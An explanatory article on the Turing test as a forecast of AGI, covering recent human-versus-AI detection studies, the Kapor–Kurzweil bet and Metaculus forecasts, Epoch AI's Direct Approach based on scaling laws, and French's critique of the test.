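Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the clues in a text from people's ability to use them. They collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only correct answers. Each of 3,824 human judges then saw one human answer beside one AI answer and had to identify either the human's or the AI's. The researchers measured the judges' sensitivity as d′, the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted to a standard scale. A d′ of 0 means guessing. They also trained a simple statistical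 model to tell the answers apart by 12 features, including length, typing errors and punctuation.

| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the statistical model | 98% | 93% |
| Human judges picking the AI's answer (d′) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Human judges picking the human's answer (d′) | 1.10 | 0.27 |

The human judges' sensitivity fell much more steeply than the statistical model's accuracy. The judges still treated length as a clue, although GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than people's, and they made little use of its heavier punctuation and fewer typos. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, reached a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 in both tasks. These were single written answers, and nobody had told the models to imitate a person, so the figures cannot be applied to live games.

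*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to live games by giving AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human in 96% of pairs when the machine had no persona, but in 59% when it had one. The original interrogators' accuracy on the same pairs fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is, was right in 89% of all pairs, and the persona made little difference. So GPT-4.5's persona hid the machine from people and largely from a strong language model, but its wording was still statistically detectable. GPTZero was much worse at spotting ELIZA (59%), whose text is unlike a language model's. The best judges were also newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar output in training.

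### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. It measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or avoids fitting their idea of an AI. Both ideas change as people get used to chatbots, so a model that passes one year may not pass the next. They also conclude that widely available models can substitute for a person in a short conversation. Their evidence supports this for casual chat between strangers, but interrogators hardly ever asked witnesses to do anything for them, as a customer seeking a refund would.

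Results in other settings are mixed. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people real Reddit discussions beside ones that Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o had generated without personas. Readers mistook the generated discussion for the real one 39% of the time. Bouleimen and colleagues compare this with a 30% threshold for passing, again mistaking Turing's prediction for his criterion. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined three-minute group chats with small, openly available models and identified participants as human or AI with 72% accuracy. The models were recognizable partly because their messages were more than three times as long as people's.

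Impersonating a particular person among friends should be harder than passing as human. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with their Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator knows the person and has to say which of two players is that person. They built an impersonator of the lead author using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends, who did not know that an AI was taking part, discussed set topics such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper. The rules discouraged personal questions that would have immediately revealed which player was the lead author.

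Interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also imitating the author, and in 7 of 20 against the author. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the experiment does not show that the AI was better than a friend or worse than the author. People imitating one another in an earlier round did about as well, and interrogators caught them in 17 of 30 games. The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the AI overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and a favourite phrase at the wrong moment. One friend said that it was "just trying to sound like" the author instead of taking part in the story.

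## Longer tests with expert judges: the Kapor–Kurzweil bet and the Metaculus questions

The interrogators who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person were students and paid volunteers, and they made small talk in most of their five-minute games. Forecasters who use a Turing test to mark the arrival of AGI have usually chosen a harder one, in which judges have hours to look for failures and, in some versions, expert knowledge of how AI systems fail.

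### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal to any program that could fool half the judges in a text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, describes the 2018 finals, which had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes by instant message. The programs had qualified by answering 20 prepared questions with no follow-up. The chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal but fell far short of silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest.

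According to the post, a suitably trained GPT-4 could probably have matched people on the prepared questions, but not in the finals, where a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Its author also noted that even a perfect program would sometimes miss the medal by bad luck. If four judges must each guess which of a pair is human, the program has an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling at least two of them.

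In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. Goostman played a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, in conversations that reportedly lasted five minutes. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a machine would pass by 2029, received congratulations from around the world but refused to count the result as a pass. He objected that the persona in effect restricted the conversation, and that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes. When he questioned Goostman himself, it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. He also asked how many marbles there were in three boxes that held two each, and it said it had forgotten the number.

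The persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass, a young person who knows little and is bad at maths, similarly lowers a judge's expectations. Kurzweil's two objections therefore also apply to that result, although GPT-4.5, unlike Goostman, can follow a conversation.

### The arguments behind the bet

Kurzweil made his bet in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

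In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) granted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win a television quiz, since both depend on recalling facts. He doubted that one could survive an open conversation about art, science, personal history and relationships. He argued that most of what people learn through their bodies, feelings and self-awareness is tacit, and that a machine cannot pick it up by reading because nobody has written it down. A "smart judge bent on exposing it" would ask about such things.

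Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, replied that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people directly. He expected scientists to reverse-engineer the biology behind emotion. He added that the test measures performance, so a machine needs only the outward abilities that go with self-awareness. He conceded that a machine must also invent a past, which is harder to defend under questioning than a real one. He therefore expected that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass.

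Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge has held up badly in short tests, since questions about human experience did little to help Jones and Bergen's interrogators. Kurzweil was right that pattern recognition would succeed where hand-written rules had failed, but language models came from training on huge amounts of text rather than from reverse-engineering the brain. A two-hour interview with the kind of judge Kapor had in mind might still turn out as he predicted.

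### The rules of the bet

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Each trial has three judges, three human foils and one computer. Every judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The foils must be strangers to the judges, and all candidates may make up their life histories. Each judge then votes on whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

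- At least two of the three judges vote that it is human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three foils.

A committee chooses the judges and foils. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve in their place, and those two members choose a third who can take a middle position. The judges need not be AI experts, though the committee can appoint some. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a test session before the final one in 2029, but Kurzweil or a member who does so must find the money for it.

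### How often a perfect imitator would pass

With only three judges, luck matters a great deal. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that judges vote it human exactly as often as they do real people. In the earlier two-party experiment with GPT-4, interrogators judged real people human 67% of the time. If the three judges decide independently at that rate, the chance that at least two of them vote for the machine is

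3 × 0.67² × 0.33 + 0.67³ ≈ 0.75

The first term is the probability of exactly two votes, and the second is the probability of all three. A perfect imitator would therefore meet this condition three quarters of the time. GPT-4, which interrogators in that experiment judged human 54% of the time, would meet it 56% of the time, so the vote does not distinguish well between the two machines. Judges with two hours would probably recognize real people more reliably. If they did so 90% of the time, the perfect imitator would get at least two votes in 97% of trials.

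Better judges would not improve a perfect imitator's chances in the ranking. A machine that seems exactly as human as its three human foils is as likely to rank in the lower half of the four as in the upper half. If all three judges agree on the order, it meets the ranking condition half the time. If their rankings are independent, ties between medians raise its chance slightly, to 9/16, or about 56%. Since the machine must meet both conditions, even a perfect imitator would pass a single trial only about half the time.

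A session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the machine has to pass. If a perfect imitator had a 50% chance of passing each trial, it would pass at least one of three 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. The committee's decision on how many passes to require could therefore determine who wins the bet.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. One of them, Matthew Barnett, wrote the question Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) and presented it as a definition of AGI. He defined the three adjectives as follows:

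- "Long" means that the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that all the judges and foils have an expert understanding of current AI systems and the ways in which they fail.
- "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the machine, and the foils do their best to show that they are human.

The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the foils. The questioning is harder than in the bet, but the scoring is much easier. With five foils, 20% is one person, so a judge counts in the machine's favour unless they rank it last of the six. A machine ranked at random would avoid last place 83% of the time, and with three judges, two of whom must count in its favour, it would pass 93% of the time. Even if each judge ranked it last half the time, three times as often as by guessing, it would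 still have an even chance of passing.

Two other Metaculus questions make a Turing test one of several conditions that a single system must meet. Anthony (2020) set four conditions in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a Turing test of the standard that would win the Loebner silver medal, do well on Winograd schemas, and reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics when given images of the exam pages. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

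The companion question is about "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". Its conditions, according to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, include a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also average at least 90% on a question set covering many fields, solve programming problems and, with a suitable robot body, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. A system that passed the Turing test but could not assemble the model would therefore not count as "general AI".

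### What forecasters expect

These medians change over time, so each needs a date. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. The table gives medians for both questions from late 2022 onwards. The 2022 figures come from a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the figure for 4 September 2026 comes from a reader's comment on the blog of AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress.

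| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 4 September 2026 | | February 2033 | AI Futures |
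| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Forecasts depend on who makes them as well as on the test. Hadshar also reports on a 2022 tournament that asked about a two-hour adversarial Turing test along with question answering, programming and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but left out the model car task. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave a median of 2060, and the experts gave 2046. Metaculus users forecast 2040 on the same day, though their version included the car.

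For Barnett's long test alone, the median forecast was 10 May 2029 in copies of the question dated 17 and 30 October 2025, with half the probability between November 2026 and October 2033. Another question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), concerns the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, and on 30 October 2025 forecasters gave a machine an 85% chance of passing. The forecast for the long test implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of 2029. The two forecasts came from different groups, 525 forecasters for the bet and 175 for the long test, but the tests also differ. The bet does not require expert judges, and its rules provide for a final session in 2029, whereas nobody has undertaken to run Barnett's test.

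Traders on the prediction market Manifold were less confident. In July 2025 they gave Kurzweil a 60% chance on the question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner.

### Why the date moved later while scores rose

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later, even though models were doing better on most benchmarks. The passage of time could explain this without any loss of confidence in AI. On 31 August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of such a system by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose they had learnt only that nobody had announced one by late July 2026. They would have had to rule out all earlier dates, which accounted for about 36% of the probability if it was spread evenly between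 the forecast dates. Half of the remaining 64% fell before the middle of 2029, which would be the new median. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so forecasters were more optimistic than they would have been if only time had passed.

Much of the wait is probably due to the Turing test. Language models had already reached human level on the Winograd sentences, and school mathematics was no longer a serious obstacle. For the Loebner condition, Metaculus's administrators expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-4.5's five-minute games do not qualify, and the Loebner Prize, which might have supplied a suitable test, no longer exists. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Forecasters had earlier been fairly hopeful. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed at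 60% by December 2024, with 791 forecasters. Someone must also arrange to test the same system on the Atari game.

By 26 October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved almost a year earlier, and the median for general AI about two years earlier. The lack of a qualifying Turing test in between cannot explain these shifts, so forecasters must have changed their minds about what AI systems could do, or about how soon somebody would test them.

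Nobody appears to have run a long adversarial Turing test, or a session under the rules of the bet. Both Metaculus questions on general AI were still open on 26 October 2026. Manifold's *AGI When?* market, which depends on a high-quality Turing test of at least two hours, was still open on 9 May 2026. One trader there called the GPT-4.5 result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or very soon, but acknowledged that five minutes fell short of the two-hour requirement. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, which used ordinary participants, also fell far short of it. Even the short tests have not produced agreement, and Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people still deny that language models have passed the Turing test at all.

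Three trials under the rules of the bet would take 72 hours of interviews. That is not an obvious obstacle, since Jones and Bergen's 1,023 five-minute games took up to 85 hours. But expert judges cost more than undergraduates, and a session would give only a handful of verdicts on the machine, while the short games gave hundreds.

### A long test as a definition of AGI

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, used an adversarial Turing test to date the arrival of AGI. The machine would compete against human foils who answer knowledge questions better than 95% of people and can consult experts on various subjects, so it could hardly pass by pleading ignorance. It would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the foils. With three judges and three foils, a machine ranked at random would pass 84% of the time.

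On average, Samotsvety's eight forecasters put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. Their good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months, so it is limited evidence about long-range forecasts like these.

Samotsvety recognized that, under this definition, judges might still identify an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable. The group therefore told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". This avoids absurd results but makes the forecasts harder to score, because two forecasters may interpret the spirit differently. A reply to the forecast noted that an AI could also pass yet have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers, and that it might pose no great danger if it had no goals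 of its own or could not overpower humanity. The reply suggested forecasting economic growth, energy use or the catastrophe itself.

The best argument for the long test is that an expert judge with two hours can test abilities that small talk does not. The judge can invent a card game, teach it in the first half-hour and play it in the second, which tests whether the machine can learn something that was not in its training data. The judge can also return after an hour to a detail of the witness's childhood, or set a problem with many steps and change one assumption halfway through. A long test also gives a machine far more chances to make a mistake. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge could ask about 88 questions in two hours. The machine imagined earlier, which fails 5% of questions, would have about a 1% chance of passing them all.

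The calculation assumes that judges ask questions that could expose the machine and notice when it fails. Judges without expertise may gain little from extra time, as in the 15-minute games. Still, far fewer systems short of AGI should pass a test with good judges than a five-minute chat, so passing would be much stronger evidence of AGI. Failing would be weaker evidence against it, because judges might recognize a system by its superhuman speed or knowledge.

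A long test could also be useful as an early warning, if forecasters knew how long AGI would take to follow. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) had an estimate of 1.3 years on 29 October 2025, from 41 forecasters. That is hard to reconcile with the main Metaculus questions, which drew about 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters. The next day, their medians for weakly general and general AI were more than five and a half years apart, and a weakly general system must already have passed a silver-level test. By October 2026 the two medians were a little over three years apart. The model car requirement in the general AI question may account for some of the difference, if the 41 forecasters had a less demanding idea of AGI.

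## Turning indistinguishable text into a forecast: Epoch's Direct Approach

The longer a judge questions an imperfect machine, the likelier it is to give itself away. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, built a forecast of transformative AI on this idea. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the Metaculus question on the long Turing test, worked with Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much text a reader must see to tell a language model's writing from a person's. The argument has four steps:

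1. A formula called a scaling law predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the model's size and training data.
2. The part of the loss above a certain minimum, the entropy of human text, measures how far the model's writing is from people's.
3. That distance determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell the two apart.
4. If a judge still cannot tell them apart after a whole research paper, the model can do the work of writing one.

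### From loss to distance

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95 nats per token. No model can reach zero loss on human text, because people's writing is not fully predictable. The lowest possible average loss, called the entropy of the text, is that of a predictor whose probabilities exactly match how likely people are to write each token next.

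In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Barnett and Besiroglu take it to be the entropy of human text.
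- A and α describe how much loss a limited size adds, and how quickly this falls as the model grows. B and β do the same for data.

The difference L − E is the excess loss. If E is the entropy, the excess loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both distributions and reads a text one token at a time, starting from even odds that a person or the model wrote it. If people would use the next word twice as often as the model would, the odds of a human author double. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, and on average each token adds L − E. The number of tokens, n, that the judge needs to reach odds of r to one is therefore about

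n ≈ ln r / (L − E)

Halving the excess loss doubles the text that the judge needs. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, points out two simplifications. First, the log odds fluctuate as the judge reads, so a particular text may take far more or fewer tokens than average. Second, the excess loss describes a judge reading human text. Machine text requires the divergence in the other direction, and the two divergences are nearly equal only when the model is already close to human.

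### Chinchilla after ten to fifteen tokens

DeepMind used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla twice because a later study corrected the constants.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
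| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Loss added by limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss added by limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Excess loss, L − E | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Tokens for ten-to-one odds | 10 | 15 |

With the original constants, each token multiplies the odds by about 1.26 on average, so ten tokens multiply them by about ten. An ideal judge would therefore recognize Chinchilla within a sentence.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches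 DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

To produce 10,000 tokens undetected, roughly the length of a long research paper, a model would need an excess loss of at most ln 10 / 10,000, or 0.00023 nats per token. Chinchilla's excess loss is nearly 1,000 times that with the original constants and 680 times with the corrected ones. Closing the gap by scaling alone would take vastly more computation. Even with the best balance of model size and training data, doubling the number of tokens a model can produce undetected takes about 90 times as much computation with the original constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones.

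The formula is also too imprecise for a target this small. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, which is 130 times the permitted excess, so nobody could tell from a model's measured loss whether it had come close enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found DeepMind's advice on balancing size and data to be robust, but that advice does not depend on knowing E so exactly. In most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), a different formula extrapolated with smaller errors than Chinchilla's.

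### Adjusting for human judges

No person knows how often people and a given model would each write "my cat". Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assumed that human judges draw the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, as if they noticed only a fraction of the evidence. They divided each change in the log odds by a slowdown factor s, which gives

n ≈ s ln r / (L − E)

They had no measurements of s. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its values from a poll of the institute's own staff, in which the median was 53 and the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. With s at 53, Chinchilla's text would pass as human for about 540 tokens by the original constants and 780 by the corrected ones. The excess loss allowed for 10,000 tokens rises to 0.012.

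This guess greatly changes the computation required, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Under the corrected formula, a model would need about 10⁴⁰ FLOP of training to pass as human for 10,000 tokens with an ideal judge, but only about 10³⁰ with a judge 53 times slower. The original formula gives about 10⁴³ and 10³². When Epoch AI built its model, the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP.

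Liu tried to estimate the slowdown factor from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly in 60% to 70% of games after reading what Liu took to be 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with the excess loss that the scaling law implies for GPT-4 and got a slowdown of 5 to 14, well below Epoch AI's median. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and Liu had to guess GPT-4's loss from its reported training computation.

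Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a more careful experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and for judging their own certainty accurately. Liu objected that nobody can calculate the exact probability that a person would write a given phrase, and suggested asking volunteers to tell two language models apart instead, because those probabilities would be known.

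A single slowdown factor may be the wrong way to describe human judges. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, suspected that people sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other. The errors of interrogators who misread the clues in GPT-4.5's messages support his suspicion, since judges who were merely slow would still have been right more than half the time. More text would not necessarily have helped these interrogators.

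The adjustment also weakens the argument it is meant to complete. In his post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett reasoned that any defect in a model's competence would give a judge something to exploit, so a model that nobody can detect has no such defects. This holds for an ideal judge, but a judge who misses 98% of the evidence may also miss a false step that invalidates a proof. An ideal judge, however, is much too strict, because a slight preference for certain adjectives would expose a model that did excellent science. The right standard is presumably somewhere between the two, but the loss cannot be used to find it, because it measures differences in style and errors of substance in the same units.

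### The forecast and its revisions

Epoch AI's interactive model combined the required computation with projections of spending on training, the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. It took the average scientific paper to be about 5,600 tokens long, but allowed for thresholds from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Transformative AI arrived in a simulated year when developers could afford the computation. With its default settings, the model gave these results:

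| Transformative AI by | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 57% |
| 2050 | 85% |
| 2100 | 91% |

The model's median year for the arrival of transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. Because the model considered arrival by 2025 unlikely, the fact that it didn't happen is only weak evidence against the forecast. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive. Barnett was blunter in his post, writing that the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. His own central estimate was that training such a system would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

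The date moved a great deal with the guesses behind it. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported a median of 2033 from the interactive model, and then varied the settings:

| Change | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Text ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

The same group put the corrected scaling constants into a separate version of the calculation, a program that Barnett and Besiroglu had published with their report. The median forecast moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median computation required fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Two versions of the method had already differed by two decades before this correction. According to Convergence Analysis, the authors intended to put the new constants into the interactive model, but its update log ends in March 2024, before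 the correction, and it still lists the old exponents.

Liu drew a very different conclusion from the same scaling law. He assumed a slowdown of 10, so that GPT-4 could pass as human for about 150 words. He estimated that reaching the 4,000 words of a typical paper by scaling alone would take about two billion times GPT-4's computation and cost 200 years of the world's economic output. His estimate holds algorithms and hardware prices fixed, whereas Epoch AI expected both to improve quickly. Liu took this estimate as a reason to think that the first AGI would need better data or a better design than a scaled-up GPT.

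Besiroglu's later views were also far from the interactive model's median. The description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast he recorded with Ege Erdil that April, gives their timelines as 2045 or later.

### A bound on the difficulty

Barnett and Besiroglu claimed only that indistinguishability is sufficient for competence, not that it is necessary, since a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no human would use. The computation needed for indistinguishability is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed for competence. Sempere thought the report should have made this clearer, and described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. If developers find a method that needs less computation than imitation, transformative AI could arrive long before any model passes the test.

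Epoch AI tried to allow for this by shifting its whole distribution towards lower values, so that a requirement of 10³² FLOP, for example, became 10³⁰. That adjustment is another guess, and it turns an upper bound into an estimate without any evidence about what a route that needs less compute would be. Barnett acknowledged in his post that the bound might be so far above the true requirement as to make the method "fairly useless".

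The bound depends on interpreting E as the entropy of the text. A reader of Barnett's post objected that E is only the limit for one kind of model trained on one kind of data. Barnett replied that the limit should equal the entropy for a sufficiently flexible model, but conceded that real models might not reach it because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Liu compared E with other estimates of the entropy of English. Chinchilla's E is about 0.54 bits per character, while most of the others, many of them upper bounds, cluster around 0.8. He suspected that the conversion from tokens to characters explains much of the difference.

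DeepMind's models also trained on text from the internet, not on scientific papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) stresses that a scaling law applies only to the kind of data it was fitted to. A model could lower its average loss on web text by learning more about recipes and football without getting better at science. Barnett agreed that the method needed a law fitted to scientific writing, which he did not have.

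### The work behind a paper

Even a perfect law for scientific text would describe only the finished text, not the research. A chemist may spend a year in the laboratory and report the result in 5,000 tokens. A model that has read enough chemistry could invent a plausible yield for a reaction that nobody has run, and a judge who sees only the paper could not tell that the number is false. Barnett answered that a process that reliably produces high-quality papers without fraud must perform all the essential steps of research. But this argument depends mostly on the condition "without fraud", which someone has to check by repeating the experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu gave their judge unlimited time and allowed the use of tools, which could include a laboratory, but the formula for n covers only what the judge can learn from token probabilities.

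A per-token average also doesn't show how the differences are distributed. An excess of 0.00023 nats per token over a 10,000-token paper could come from thousands of tiny differences in style, or from a single token that is ten times as likely from the model as from a person, such as a wrong sign in the central equation of an otherwise perfect paper. The formula gives both papers the same score, though the one with the wrong sign is worthless. Sempere raised the general point that a model might be almost indistinguishable most of the time and still make occasional obvious slips.

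He was also unsure about an assumption Barnett and Besiroglu needed to apply their formula to text, that a long enough sample of language represents the whole. A new discovery is by definition missing from earlier papers. Barnett told readers that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches of text. He added that language models already write things their training data does not contain. He agreed that science needs more than good thinking and that such a model might not have a large economic effect immediately. On that reading, the Direct Approach forecasts long, coherent reasoning, and the claim that this leads to transformative AI needs a separate argument.

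### Training that does not reward imitation

The link between loss and competence was closest for models trained only to predict text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, such as when its code passes tests or people rate its reply highly. Unless the reward includes sounding human, the model can get better at the task while its writing becomes less like human writing. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-5's answers were correct, but a simple statistical model could still recognize them easily.

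Barnett and Besiroglu expected something like this. They wrote that future transformative models might not be trained to copy people, but that the difficulty of copying would still set an upper limit on how hard it could be to reach human-level performance. The reply is logically sound, since an easier method cannot make copying harder. But it leaves forecasters without a way to measure progress. They could once hope to track it by watching the excess loss fall towards zero, but a model trained for results may write better programs every year and remain just as easy to tell from a person.

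## When being better than human gives the machine away

A machine can be easy to recognize because it does something better than people do. In 1950, Turing discussed the claim that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In his own sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. A person who forgot to carry from the tens column to the hundreds would get this answer, though Turing did not say whether he intended the mistake.

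Turing also considered the reverse game, in which a man pretends to be a machine. The man's slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

### A score that falls on both sides

Suppose that adults average 70 out of 100 on an arithmetic test, with a standard deviation of 10 and scores that follow a bell curve. One machine scores 40 and another scores 100. The second is far more capable, but the two scores are equally unlike a typical human's, because both are three standard deviations from the average, where scores are about 90 times rarer than at the average itself. A machine that improves from 40 to 70 becomes both more capable and more humanlike. If it then improves from 70 to 100, it becomes more capable again, but only as humanlike as it was at 40.

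A machine's superior ability gives it away only if the interrogator tests that ability and knows what people can do. Interrogators in five-minute games seldom posed hard problems, though some took a witness's ignorance as a sign that it was human.

### French's seagulls

A machine can also differ from people without being better or worse. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that anything able to pass Turing's test would be intelligent. But he thought only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so he considered the test nearly useless for studying intelligence in general.

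He illustrated this with an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify that a machine can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail. Anything that passes the test can fly, but the test detects only things that fly like the local seagulls.

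French's interrogator would expose a machine with what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal unconscious associations between ideas. She first puts the questions to a sample of people, then puts them to both witnesses and identifies the human as the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average. Some questions depend on timing. People recognize "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", and a machine would have to reproduce such differences for countless pairs of words. Others ask for ratings that no dictionary lists, such as how well "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. French thought that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly".

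French argued that such questions could not be banned to make the test fairer, even though they have little obvious connection with intelligence. In his view, nobody could draw the line, because making analogies and sorting things into categories depend on the same associations, and any good test of intelligence would include those abilities. The body also affects the answers. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees, which would experience cycling, long trousers and crowded hallways quite differently. An interrogator could detect this, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence.

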